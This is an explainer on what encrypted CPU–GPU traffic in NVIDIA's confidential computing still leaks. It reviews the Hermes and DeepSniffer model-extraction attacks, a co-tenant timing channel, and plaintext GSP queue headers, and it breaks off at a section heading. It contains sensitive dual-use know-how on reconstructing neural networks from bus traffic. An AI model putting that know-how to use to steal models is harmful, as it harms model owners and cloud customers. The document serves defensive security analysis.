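# What encrypted CPU–GPU transfers still reveal in GPU confidential computing

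## How a confidential VM exchanges data with a confidential GPU

GPU confidential computing is a set of hardware and software protections that let a customer run work on a rented graphics processor (GPU) without trusting the company that operates the machine. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version with its H100 GPU. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The main processor encrypts the CVM's memory and blocks everything else on the machine from accessing it. The GPU also blocks outside access to most of its own memory. The CVM and GPU exchange data over PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects a processor to its add-in devices. The design treats this bus as untrusted, so secret data must be encrypted when it crosses.

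Whoever runs the machine can see when encrypted blocks move and how large they are. They can use this to try to infer the shape of the customer's neural network, the number of requests it handles at once, and perhaps something about the requests themselves. How much they can learn depends on the route the data takes.

### Two protected memories with no direct road between them

A GPU has its own memory and thousands of small arithmetic units. A program on the CPU uses it by copying data into GPU memory, launching kernels (programs that run on the GPU), and copying the results back. One layer of a neural network usually needs one or more kernels. For large copies, the GPU itself reads or writes main memory over PCIe by direct memory access (DMA) while the CPU does other work. A unit called the IOMMU translates each address the device uses and checks that the device is allowed to access it.

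On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several virtual machines, can read the VMs' data. A confidential VM (CVM), built on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, prevents this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) describes how an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts everything passing between the CPU and a CVM's private memory, using a temporary key unique to that CVM. The hypervisor, the host operating system and the administrators (together, the host) all count as possible attackers.

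The processor blocks devices such as network cards and disks from accessing the confidential VM's private memory. To send data to a device, the VM encrypts it and puts the ciphertext in a shared page, where the device can fetch it. This works well for a disk, which can store data without decrypting it. A GPU has to compute on the plaintext, so it needs its own key and protected memory to hold the decrypted data.

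Protected GPU memory, which NVIDIA calls the Compute Protected Region, takes up most of the memory on the card. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) describes the barriers around it. A firewall on the PCIe side blocks the CPU from all of this memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. Only the DMA engines, not the arithmetic units, can read or write outside the region, and only with encryption on. Data inside the region is in plaintext because NVIDIA considers memory mounted in the same package as the GPU safe from everyday physical attack tools.

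Gu and colleagues tested the register barrier by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register window in 4-byte steps, as a hostile host might. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of those registers mean.

The CPU blocks the GPU from accessing the VM's private memory, and the GPU blocks the CPU from accessing GPU memory. Both processors and the host can access pages that the VM has marked as shared. NVIDIA's driver reserves some of these pages as a bounce buffer (or staging buffer), which holds encrypted data during transfers between the VM and the GPU.

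### One copy to the GPU and one copy back

Suppose a program in the CVM copies a block of model weights to the GPU. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *PipeLLM*, set out the path on an H100, and NVIDIA's own descriptions agree with theirs:

1. The program calls the usual copy function of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Its code needs no change. The CUDA library detects confidential mode and encrypts the block on the CPU, using a key that the GPU also holds and a counter, the initialization vector (IV).
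2. The library places the ciphertext in the bounce buffer, together with an authentication tag, a short fingerprint that only a holder of the key can compute.
3. A copy engine, the GPU unit that moves data over PCIe, fetches the ciphertext by DMA.
4. The copy engine computes the tag again from its own key and its own counter. If the two tags differ, decryption fails and the transfer ends in an error.
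5. If they match, the plaintext goes into protected GPU memory, where kernels can use it.

The IV never crosses the bus. Both sides start from the same value when the system initializes, and each adds one after every transfer.

To return a result, the copy engine encrypts it inside the GPU and writes the ciphertext across PCIe into the bounce buffer. The driver copies the ciphertext into private memory, checks the tag and decrypts it. To signal to the VM that the data has arrived, the GPU can write a small completion marker, which the copy engine encrypts like any other data. If the GPU raises an interrupt instead, the hypervisor has to pass it on to the VM, as Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024) explains for Azure. Host software therefore helps signal the transfer, although it cannot read the transferred data.

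In an analysis of where confidential mode loses time, the vendor Tinfoil (2026) points out that the encrypted crossing slows commands and bare synchronization signals as well as bulk data. How a kernel launch crosses is less certain, because the CUDA driver is closed source. Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's calls to an encryption library and saw which keys it fetched. From that they inferred, in what they label speculation, that large objects, such as weights and kernel code, travel through the copy engines, while a security processor on the GPU pulls in small ones, such as kernel arguments.

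Newer hardware still uses a bounce buffer. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) specify one for Hopper, the H100's generation, and for two GPUs from the next generation, Blackwell. Gu and colleagues found the same in the notes for a later driver, version 590. However, NVIDIA plans to let the GPU access private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link.

### The engines and their 44 keys

Before the first copy, the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM and the firmware on the GPU run a key exchange and agree on a master secret. The VM also asks the GPU for an attestation report, a signed statement of its identity, firmware and mode, so that a hostile host cannot quietly substitute a fake card or leave the protections off. Both sides then derive session keys from the master secret. Gu and colleagues, working on an eight-GPU H100 server with one GPU assigned to a CVM, found 44 of them:

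| Engine | What it does | Session keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP (GPU System Processor) | Carries out management requests from the driver | 6: two for requests and replies, two for memory transfers, two for fault reports |
| SEC2 (security processor) | Verifies signed commands, decrypts data, wipes freed memory | 6: one encryption key and one signing key for each of three kinds of channel (user programs, kernel drivers, memory wiping) |
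| Copy engines | Move data over PCIe, encrypting or decrypting it | 32: eight logical engines, two directions, two privilege levels |

The eight logical copy engines have 32 keys in total. Each engine has one pair of keys for user programs and another for the operating system's kernel drivers. In each pair, one key is for data going to the GPU and the other is for data coming back. Several channels can share an engine and its keys, but each channel has its own IV counters.

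All six keys in SEC2's row protect traffic from the CPU to the GPU, because SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt. Anything it reports back to the driver is therefore unprotected. The GSP can encrypt traffic in both directions, but it leaves the headers of its message queues in plaintext.

### What the encryption hides and what it leaves alone

NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, a standard method of authenticated encryption: it keeps data secret and exposes tampering in one operation. From the key *K*, the IV and a block number *i*, the cipher generates a pad that looks random, and it combines the pad with the plaintext bit by bit:

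*Cᵢ* = *Pᵢ* ⊕ Pad(*K*, IV, *i*)

An observer without the key can learn practically nothing about the plaintext's content from the ciphertext. Because the IV changes, two identical prompts produce unrelated ciphertext. If the key and IV both stayed the same, identical messages would produce identical ciphertext, and an observer could recognize repeats.

The tag lets the receiver detect tampering. If the host flips a bit in the bounce buffer, the tags no longer match. If the host replays a valid block, the check fails because the GPU's counter has advanced. Swapping the order of two blocks on one channel fails for the same reason.

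AES-GCM does not hide a message's length. It encrypts the message with a keystream of the same length, so a 1,000-byte message becomes 1,000 bytes of ciphertext plus a tag of at most 16 bytes. Software could pad every message before encrypting it, but that is a separate design choice and adds overhead. The closed-source CUDA driver may split or group copies before staging them, so the blocks an observer sees in the buffer may not match the program's copy calls one for one.

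Nor does the cipher affect when a transfer happens. It runs when the program asks for a copy, and the program asks when it has something to send. Encryption can even add a timing signal of its own. Tan and colleagues measured how long a copy call to the GPU took to return:

| Size of copy | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 1.43 µs | 14.93 µs |
| 128 KB | 1.17 µs | 22.81 µs |
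| 1 MB | 1.19 µs | 162.5 µs |
| 32 MB | 1.43 µs | 5,252.1 µs |

With confidential mode off, the copy call hands the work to the GPU and returns almost at once, whatever the size. With it on, the CPU encrypts the data before the call returns, and going from 1 MB to 32 MB multiplies the delay by about 32. These timings were measured inside the VM, not from the host, but they show that the duration of a large copy also indicates its size. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a performance post on Blackwell GPUs, likewise notes that confidential mode can make many copies effectively synchronous when they would otherwise run in the background. The program then waits for the copy, which changes the spacing of its later transfers.

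### Who can watch

NVIDIA's threat model, described in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), covers software attacks, basic physical attacks, rollback to older software, cryptographic attacks and replay. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and it excludes denial of service because the host can always cut the power. Gu and colleagues explain that, under this model, an attacker may both monitor and manipulate traffic on the bus between CPU and GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) surveys designs for protected execution on GPUs and finds that essentially all of them assume an attacker who controls the host's software and can passively snoop on PCIe.

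The research covers three kinds of observer, and what they can see differs enough that evidence about one may not apply to another.

**Host software** has the easiest access. The hypervisor configures which addresses the GPU may reach, so it can find the shared pages, read them at any time and record when they change. Gu and colleagues used this access to dump shared memory from the hypervisor. Host software can also time the interrupts it forwards. It cannot read the VM's private memory or protected GPU memory, or directly observe a kernel running on the GPU. If it polls a shared page, it will miss any block that another block overwrites between two reads.

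**A device on the PCIe link** misses much less than polling software, which can overlook short exchanges. Engineers routinely debug new hardware with bus analyzers, which sit between the host and a card and record every exchange. On a confidential GPU, such a device would capture encrypted payloads, because NVIDIA's scheme encrypts the data before it reaches the link. The link's own packets still need readable headers that give an address and a length, so the observer can log the direction, size and time of each packet. This requires physical access to the server, which a cloud provider's staff have but a remote intruder does not.

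**A co-tenant** is another customer on the same machine, with no special privileges and no view of the bounce buffer or the bus. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a co-tenant can still detect a neighbor's transfers. The attacker rents a different GPU in the same server, reserves a buffer in main memory, and runs a kernel that repeatedly reads the buffer and times the reads. When the victim's GPU moves data to main memory, this traffic competes with the attacker's reads for the same memory controller and slows them down.

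The slowdown depends on how many memory pages the victim's transfers touch, as well as on the amount of data. With the victim moving 4 GB per second in both cases, the attacker's reads took a median of 80 nanoseconds longer when the victim spread its transfers over many pages than when it reused a small region. Song and colleagues attribute this to the IOMMU, which caches recent address translations. A transfer that touches too many pages overflows the cache, and the IOMMU must then look up translations in tables in the same main memory. Switching the IOMMU off removed the signal, and switching it back on restored it. Moving the victim to a different memory controller also removed nearly all of the signal.

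A co-tenant therefore learns roughly when a neighbor is moving data, for how long, and over how wide a range of memory, but can't identify individual transfers or their exact sizes. The tenants in these experiments were separate processes, containers or user accounts rather than confidential VMs, which could affect the results. If NVIDIA's driver keeps reusing a small bounce buffer, the victim would resemble the case where the attacker's reads stayed close to their idle speed. Testing this would require a measurement in confidential mode.

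### What NVIDIA says about side channels

A side channel lets someone learn a secret from the observable effects of a computation instead of from its data. NVIDIA's documents cover side channels in several places, but mostly ones other than the size and timing of transfers.

Nertney and Mandakolathur's section on side-channel attacks is about management hardware. Technicians use a server's baseboard management controller, a small secondary computer, to log in, update firmware and inspect devices. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks every path from this controller to customer data and gives it only basic health information. The mode also disables JTAG, a debugging port. Their lists of threats in scope and out of scope do not mention traffic analysis. One stated goal, that interposers on buses such as PCIe "cannot leak data or code", comes close, but read literally it does not cover the size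 of an encrypted block.

Performance counters are hardware registers that tally events inside the GPU, and developers use them to find out why a program is slow. An attacker could use these detailed counts to infer what the GPU is doing, so full confidential mode turns all the counters off. Developers who need them can boot the GPU in a separate mode, CC-DevTools, which keeps the same data paths but turns the counters back on. The attestation report records the mode, so a customer can tell if the host has chosen the wrong one. Turning off the counters does not stop an observer outside the GPU from timing activity in the bounce buffer.

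The driver encrypts command buffers, synchronization signals and error information as well as user data. In its post introducing the H100's confidential mode, NVIDIA claims that this "prevents side-channel attacks on the user data." Encrypting a command stops the host from reading which kernel the program launched and with what arguments, but the command still occupies space in the buffer at a particular moment, so the claim is too strong if it is meant to cover size and timing.

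In its 2025 release notes, NVIDIA warns that an attacker with superuser access to the host could passively capture ciphertext and try to break it or the key. The concern is that a key becomes less secure after very heavy use, so NVIDIA recommends changing keys, where the mode supports it, or restarting the VM. New keys don't change the length or timing of the traffic.

The same notes list CUDA's functions for timing events on the GPU as unsupported in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't describe this as a side-channel defense and says it might enable the functions later. Software inside the VM can already work around the restriction by reading the GPU's global timer register, as does an inference library described in the performance post on Blackwell.

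Gu and colleagues are more cautious than NVIDIA about what encryption achieves. Before GPUs had a confidential mode, researchers had reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses. Gu and colleagues think encrypting those buses makes such analysis "more challenging".

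## How earlier attacks rebuilt neural networks from PCIe traffic

Gu and colleagues are referring to two attacks, DeepSniffer and Hermes. Both predate the H100, and both assume an attacker who has physical access to the machine but does not own the neural network running on it. Hermes read plaintext from the PCIe bus and copied entire networks, including every weight (the numbers a network learns in training). DeepSniffer recovered only the architecture, meaning which layers a network has, how they connect and roughly how large they are. But it did so without reading the content of any message, which makes it the more worrying precedent for encrypted traffic.

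### Hermes: copying a network off the bus

Some companies sell a trained network inside a device, such as a surveillance system or a self-driving car, and charge a yearly license fee. In *Hermes Attack* (preprint 2020, USENIX Security 2021), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues asked whether a customer with physical access to the device could steal the network. They assumed that the vendor had protected the host and the GPU separately, with measures such as secure boot, disk encryption and a protected enclave on the CPU. The link between the two was still unprotected, and the customer could attach a PCIe protocol analyzer to it.

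The recorded traffic is hard to interpret because NVIDIA does not document its command formats, the CPU never sends layer names, and only 1% to 2% of the packets help with the reconstruction. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran networks they already knew to learn what each kind of traffic looks like before they analyzed the victim's traffic.

In this offline phase, they first worked out the formats of the data-movement command, which copies data into GPU memory, and the kernel-launch command, which starts a kernel. They repeatedly copied chosen data to the GPU and searched the recording for it, then repeatedly launched kernels with known arguments and searched for those. Each command starts with a header of nine 32-bit words. The third word is an address in GPU memory, the fifth is the length of the data that follows, and the ninth is the command type.

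Next, the researchers matched kernels to layers. Different types of layer use different kernels, and developers mostly take these from standard libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, so each kernel's compiled binary stays much the same across programs. The program sends each binary to the GPU in a data-movement command, and every launch command contains the address of the binary it starts. The researchers traced each launch back to its binary, then lined up the sequence with a log from NVIDIA's profiling tool to build a lookup table from binaries to layer types.

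They also noted where each setting sits among a kernel's arguments. The number of filters in a convolution layer, for instance, is at word 101 on one card, 98 on another and 95 on the third, so an attacker needs a separate profile for each GPU model.

In the online phase, the victim network classifies a single image while the analyzer records. The attacker then works through four steps:

1. **Sort the packets.** To fetch data from main memory, the GPU sends a read request, and the data comes back in one or more completion packets with the same tag as the request. Answers to different requests can overtake one another. The attacker joins the packets that share a tag and puts them in the order of the original requests.
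2. **Extract the commands.** The attacker searches for the known headers and collects the data that follows each one. Unrelated packets often sit in between. A packet that continues at the next memory address probably belongs to the same command, so at a gap the attacker scans ahead a limited distance for the continuation. Collection stops when the number of bytes matches the length in the header.
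3. **Build the data-flow graph.** Each kernel launch becomes a point in the graph. Its arguments include the addresses it reads from and writes to, and if one kernel writes where another later reads, the attacker draws a line between them. The lookup table then turns each point into a layer. Some settings come straight from the arguments. Others follow from the presence of a kernel: if a kernel that adds a bias runs, the layer uses a bias.
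4. **Recover the weights.** The software often duplicates the weights inside GPU memory before using them, so a kernel's arguments point to the duplicate. The attacker goes backwards, from the launch to the duplicate, from the duplicate to the original address, and from there to the data-movement command that carried the weights across the bus.

Very large blocks of weights caused a further problem, because they travel in a different command whose header gives no length. Zhu and colleagues calculated the length from settings they had already recovered. A convolution layer with filters of width *w* and height *h*, *c*ᵢₙ input channels and *c*ₒᵤₜ output channels has

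number of weights = *w* × *h* × *c*ᵢₙ × *c*ₒᵤₜ

A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights. An attacker who sees the size of a block of weights can therefore narrow down the shape of the layer.

The researchers attacked three small image classifiers, each on three GeForce cards: a GT 730, a GTX 1080 Ti and an RTX 2080 Ti.

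| Network | Layers | Parameters | Time to rebuild | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST model | 8 | 544,522 | 5–11 minutes | 98.25% | 98.25% |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 11–17 minutes | 93.59% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 | 72 | 274,442 | 6–10 minutes | 91.45% | 91.45% |

On the GT 730, classifying one image with the MNIST model produced 1,077,756 packets after a first round of filtering, and only about 20,000 (2%) were useful. All nine copies exactly matched the accuracy of the originals on 10,000 test images. The copies lacked dropout layers, which operate only during training, and sometimes listed an activation function as a separate layer, but neither difference changes the network's output.

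These networks are tiny by today's standards, but the equipment was already near its limit. The analyzer had 8 GB of memory, 4 GB for each direction, and a version of VGG16 with about 500 MB of weights produced slightly more traffic than the analyzer could hold. Zhu and colleagues point to analyzers with 64 GB and suggest recording a large network in pieces over several runs. A model that fills the 80 GB of an H100 would overflow even a 64 GB analyzer, but an attacker with enough money could probably solve this storage problem.

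Zhu and colleagues listed encryption as the first defense, but objected that ordinary GPUs had no hardware for it. This was true of the GeForce cards, but the H100 has encryption hardware.

### DeepSniffer: inferring layers from volumes and durations

In *DeepSniffer*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who takes apart one device to attack every other device that runs the same network. They assume the attacker can see bus addresses but cannot read the data, so they say the attack works even on encrypted data.

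On the memory bus, which connects the GPU to its own memory chips, the attacker sees the address of each read or write, so it can add up how much data each kernel reads and writes. On the PCIe bus, the attacker sees control messages when a kernel starts and when it finishes, and the time between them is the kernel's duration.

From these observations, the attacker calculates five numbers for every kernel:

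- its duration
- the volume of data it reads
- the volume of data it writes
- the ratio of its input to its output, counting what the previous kernel wrote as the input
- how far back in the sequence its most distant source of input lies

Five numbers are often too few to identify a layer. A classifier that looked at each kernel in isolation got about 30% of them wrong on average, and more than half in deep networks. The order of the layers helps, because designers usually follow a convolution with normalization or an activation function, and hardly ever with a fully connected layer. Speech recognition is similar, since single sounds are ambiguous but some sequences of words are far more likely than others. Hu and colleagues borrowed its methods, using a recurrent neural network and a decoder that searches for the most probable sequence as a whole. They generated 8,500 random networks and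 used 80% for training and the rest for validation.

They measured the result with the layer error rate:

error rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions needed to correct the sequence) ÷ (length of the true sequence)

| Network | What the attacker observes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Durations and volumes | 1.7% |
| AlexNet | Durations and volumes | 2.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Durations, volumes and memory addresses | 4.0% |
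| ResNet-152 | Durations, volumes and memory addresses | 6.8% |
| NASNet-Large | Durations, volumes and memory addresses | 14.4% |

The method also tolerates noisy measurements. When the researchers raised the random noise in the five numbers from 5% to 30%, the average error rate rose from 8% to 16%.

The memory addresses then show how the layers connect. When a network is answering queries, the GPU only reads the weights and the input image. The intermediate results, called feature maps, are the only data it writes and later reads again. So if layer *j* writes to an address and layer *i* later reads from it, *j* feeds *i*:

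Reads(*i*) ∩ Writes(*j*) ≠ ∅

Hu and colleagues estimated feature map sizes using ReLU, a common activation function. ReLU kernels miss the GPU's cache more than 98% of the time, so the volume they read from memory nearly equals the size of their input. The researchers derived the sizes of neighboring layers from that input size. For most layer types, the estimated feature map sizes were up to 98% accurate. Several combinations of filter size and channel count can fit the same volume, and the researchers picked among them at random.

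DeepSniffer recovers a network's architecture but not its weights. To test how useful the architecture is on its own, Hu and colleagues used adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. They trained substitute networks, built adversarial images that fooled the substitutes, and tried the same images on the victim, a ResNet-18.

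| Architecture of the substitutes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Mixed, unrelated families | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| ResNet family, other sizes | 43% |
| Extracted with DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

The extracted architectures did this well even though their layer dimensions were guesses that differed from the victim's. The 43% for the ResNet family suggests that an attacker gains something from knowing only a network's family. A leak can therefore be much coarser than DeepSniffer's and still be useful, at least for this kind of attack on image classifiers.

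An important weakness of the experiment is that Hu and colleagues emulated a bus probe instead of using one. They ran the networks on an NVIDIA K40 and took the durations and volumes from the GPU's performance counters. They cite existing tools to argue that real snooping is practical. Still, we can learn from their error rates how much an attacker could infer from good measurements, but much less about how hard those measurements are to get.

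Zhu and colleagues compare Hermes with an earlier version of the work, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019). They say it recovers part of the architecture but none of the weights.

### What confidential mode takes away

The table lists what each attack relied on and what happens to it on a confidential GPU with memory in its package, such as the H100.

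| Input | Attack | What the attacker used it for | In confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, size and time of PCIe packets | Hermes | Sorting the recording | Still visible on the link |
| Command headers | Hermes | Finding the useful 2% | Hidden for the customer's programs |
| Kernel binaries | Hermes | Identifying layer types | Hidden; lengths may show |
| Kernel arguments | Hermes | Connecting layers, reading settings | Hidden |
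| Weights | Hermes | Copying the network | Hidden; lengths may show |
| Start and finish messages | DeepSniffer | Measuring kernel durations | Content hidden; timing may show |
| Addresses and volumes in GPU memory | DeepSniffer | Layer types, connections and sizes | No longer on an exposed bus |

Hermes would fail at its second step. The attacker could still sort the packets, because PCIe packet headers stay readable, but the command headers are now encrypted. The IV changes with every transfer, so the same header encrypts to different bytes each time, and the attacker has no fixed pattern to search for. Analyzing only sizes and times also becomes harder, because the attacker can no longer use the content to discard the irrelevant 98% of a million packets.

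The lookup table of kernel binaries becomes useless for the same reason, since it matches exact bytes. Matching lengths might partly replace it. An attacker could download NVIDIA's public libraries, measure the kernels in them, and look for encrypted copies of the same length. Whether this would work depends on how the closed-source CUDA driver groups kernels when it loads them. Gu and colleagues explain that loading happens while the program initializes, so a match would identify kernels that the program might use, but not which ones ran, in what order or how often. This idea is an inference from how the system works and from the public availability of the libraries, and neither attack tested it.

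**Kernel arguments** are probably the attacker's biggest loss after the weights. On an ordinary GPU, the CPU sends them across PCIe in plaintext, along with a launch configuration that gives the number of threads, the memory the kernel needs and the location of its code. Hermes used the GPU addresses in these arguments to connect layers into a data-flow graph, which it can't do now that the arguments are encrypted. PCIe packet headers still contain addresses, but those for bulk copies point to the bounce buffer, not to the GPU addresses Hermes needs.

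The path that Tan and colleagues traced on an H100 is good evidence that bulk data such as weights is encrypted. For kernel code, arguments and launch configurations, we have only the inference by Gu and colleagues described earlier, and they mark the status of CUDA as unknown in their summary of data paths. NAND Research (2024), an analyst firm, reports that NVIDIA encrypts and signs command buffers and kernels, but this is a secondary account.

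NVIDIA's driver for unified memory, which gives the CPU and GPU a common address space, offers some more direct support. The driver is open source, so Gu and colleagues could follow its commands. Most of them cross PCIe encrypted, and the GPU keeps the corresponding queues in protected memory. The exceptions are in the setup and management channels. It would be surprising if NVIDIA protected page tables this carefully but sent a customer's kernel arguments in plaintext, though nobody outside the company has published a full check.

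Encrypting PCIe does not affect DeepSniffer's memory traces, but the H100's packaging makes them harder to collect. On the K40, the memory chips are separate from the GPU, and a probe can reach their wiring on the circuit board. On the H100, an attacker would have to open the GPU package to reach the wiring, which Gu and colleagues warn has a high chance of destroying the chip.

Four of DeepSniffer's five numbers come from the memory bus, as do its methods for finding connections and estimating sizes. All of that is gone, and only the kernel's duration is left. (The performance counters that stood in for a bus probe are gone too, since full confidential mode turns them off.)

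Packaging defeats DeepSniffer by keeping memory addresses off the circuit board. A future confidential GPU with memory chips outside the package could expose those addresses again, and encrypting the contents of memory would not be enough to prevent the attack. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack on specialized neural network accelerators that used memory access patterns to recover the architecture and parameters of encrypted models.

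**Kernel durations** are the DeepSniffer input that an attacker might still be able to measure in confidential mode. The start and finish signals of the customer's kernels are encrypted, but something still has to cross the bus, and an observer may be able to time it. Hu and colleagues never tested durations alone. Even in their weaker scenario, the attacker also knew how much each kernel read and wrote, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for a confidential GPU. The volume of PCIe traffic can't simply replace the missing memory volumes, because feature maps normally stay in GPU memory between layers. Durations can matter for other secrets, however. Zhu and colleagues cite an attack that used kernel execution times to predict how a network would classify an image.

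### What stays out of reach

The weights are the best protected part of the model. The VGG16 that Hermes copied has 15 million parameters, which take up about 480 million bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. If a confidential VM sends them to the GPU in one block, the observer learns the block's length, a number that fits in 26 bits. The length reveals how many parameters there are but nothing about their values. Sending one block per layer would reveal more about the shape of the network, but still not the values.

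Timing doesn't help much either, because in ordinary matrix multiplication the GPU performs the same operations whatever the numbers are. Software that skips zeros to save time is an exception, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe a timing attack on networks that use it. Their attack predicted the network's classifications but did not copy its weights.

An attacker also cannot recover the exact kernel code, which matters to companies that write their own, or settings that affect neither the size nor the timing of a transfer. It is less clear whether an attacker could recover the connections between layers. Neither attack's method for finding them still works, but an attacker who recognized the general architecture could fill them in from published designs. For a company that fine-tunes a public model on private data, the more realistic danger is that an observer might identify the public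 model. The changes made by the private training would remain secret because they are in the weights.

Attackers can also observe a GPU without using the PCIe bus. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered the weights of convolution layers from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA GPUs. *Peering Inside the Black Box* presents ModelSpy, which uses such emissions to extract a network's complete architecture from several meters away, even through walls. Encrypting PCIe traffic does not stop these emissions, since the GPU produces them as it computes on plaintext.

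## Management traffic whose headers stay readable

Hermes and DeepSniffer both targeted GPUs without a confidential mode. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (preprint July 2025, final version presented at MLSys 2026), Gu, Stephen and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University examined an H100 with the mode switched on. They traced the routes data takes between the CVM and the GPU and checked whether it stays secret and unaltered on each.

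NVIDIA encrypts the sensitive contents on the routes the researchers could inspect, but several headers, queue positions and completion signals stay in plaintext in memory that the host can read. These are part of how the driver starts the GPU, allocates its memory and wipes that memory afterwards. The researchers could not fully inspect the route that carries prompts, weights and kernel launches, because its software is closed-source.

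### Watching from inside the VM and from the host

Three NVIDIA drivers run in the CVM. The kernel-mode driver starts the GPU and manages its resources. The UVM driver handles unified memory. The CUDA user-mode driver runs inside the customer's program and prepares its copies and kernel launches.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of the kernel-mode and UVM drivers, so Gu and colleagues modified both to log requests to the GPU and the keys protecting them. They couldn't do this with the CUDA driver, so they logged only its calls to the open drivers and to an encryption library.

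They also dumped the shared memory that holds the driver's requests to the GPU from the hypervisor, and checked which fields an attacker there could read. For most of the other routes, the evidence comes from source code and from logs inside the VM. This is good evidence of where the driver puts each piece of data and whether it encrypts it, but not of how well an outsider could follow the traffic in practice.

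Their eight-GPU server had two 84-core AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP enabled. Its confidential mode did not support several GPUs at once, so they assigned only one to a CVM. They used two CVMs with 64 GB of memory each. One ran Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4 with NVIDIA driver 550.54.15 and CUDA 12.4, and the other ran Ubuntu 22.04 with driver 570.86.15 and CUDA 12.8. The results come from one GPU generation and one make of CPU.

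### A verdict on each of six data paths

Gu and colleagues sorted the traffic into six data paths and judged each for confidentiality (whether the host can learn something) and integrity (whether the host can change something). In the table, "low risk" is their rating for a potential weakness, and "no issue" means they observed none.

| Data path | GPU engines | Confidentiality | Integrity | Main finding |
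|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from the driver to the GSP | GSP | Confirmed leak | Low risk | Message headers and queue positions are in plaintext |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | GSP | Low risk | No issue | Duration depends on size |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | GSP | Low risk | No issue | The host can see a pointer move with each new fault |
| Unified memory | SEC2, copy engines | Confirmed leak | Low risk | The setup channel's queue and completion signals are in plaintext |
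| Memory scrubbing (wiping) | SEC2 | Confirmed leak | Low risk | Commands and completion signals are in plaintext |
| CUDA | SEC2, copy engines | Unknown | Unknown | Closed-source software |

A confirmed leak here means that the host can read something it should not, whether or not the researchers extracted a customer's secret.

### The request queue between the driver and the GSP

The driver sends management requests, known as remote procedure calls, to the GSP through a command queue in shared memory. The GSP returns results and event notices through an adjacent status queue.

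Gu and colleagues describe how a request travels:

1. The driver fills in a header with a sequence number and an element count.
2. It encrypts the command and its parameters in the CVM's private memory.
3. It computes a checksum over the header and the encrypted command, and adds the checksum to the header.
4. It copies the plaintext header and the encrypted command into the command queue.
5. The GSP verifies the checksum and the authentication tag, decrypts the command and carries it out.

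The GSP answers in the same way with a separate key, so its replies also consist of a readable header and an encrypted body.

| Part of the message or queue | Can the host read it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Command, parameters and results | No | Nothing directly |
| Authentication tag and checksum | Yes | Nothing about the command, because the driver computes them from ciphertext |
| Sequence number | Yes | How many messages the sender has sent |
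| Element count | Yes | Roughly how large the message is |
| Write and read positions | Yes | When a new message arrives and when the other side has taken it |

A host that polls the queue can calculate exactly how many messages it missed from the gap between two sequence numbers. In the memory dump that Gu and colleagues showed at MLSys, the current request had sequence number 2,186 and an element count of 1.

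The host can't directly read which command the driver has sent. Each message has two headers, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*. The element header mostly holds the data needed to manage the queue, and a separate header identifies the function to run. Of the two, only the element header is in the researchers' list of plaintext structures. In their dump, the bytes after it look random, so the encryption evidently covers the function header.

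#### What the element count reveals

The element count is an indirect clue to the command because it gives the number of queue slots the message takes up. Debian's *cmdq.rs*, a source file from an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, lays the queue out as an array of page-sized slots. The H100 dump has 63 slots of 4,096 bytes each. A message that doesn't fit in one slot takes up several.

The fields listed in the Linux Kernel Mailing List's *[PATCH 05/10] gpu*, a patch for the same open-source driver, add up to an element header of 48 bytes. If each message has one such header, then a message with *m* bytes after it takes up

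*n* = ⌈(48 + *m*) ÷ 4,096⌉

slots, where the brackets mean rounding up. Anything up to 4,048 bytes has a count of 1. A count of 3 means that the message has between 8,145 and 12,240 bytes.

For most requests, the count probably reveals little, since a count of 1 fits any small command. Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's requests and decoded them with a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit. They concluded that a count above 1 identifies the type of request "with high accuracy", though they give no figure. This is presumably because few types of command are that large. An attacker would need a similar log of requests from their own machine to learn the size of each command, much as Hermes needed a profiling phase.

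#### What the host could change

The host can also write to the queue. It can't forge a command without the key, but it can alter the read and write positions that determine which messages each side looks at next. Gu and colleagues warn that the host could reorder, repeat or drop requests this way.

The sequence number probably limits the damage from manipulated requests. In the published dump, the same number, 2,186, also appears in the field for additional authenticated data (readable data that the tag protects against changes). If the GSP checks it, a repeated or reordered request should fail. The researchers discuss the manipulation as a possibility but report no attack that used it, which fits their rating of low risk. Dropping requests would mostly cause denial of service, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

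### Timing small transfers through the GSP

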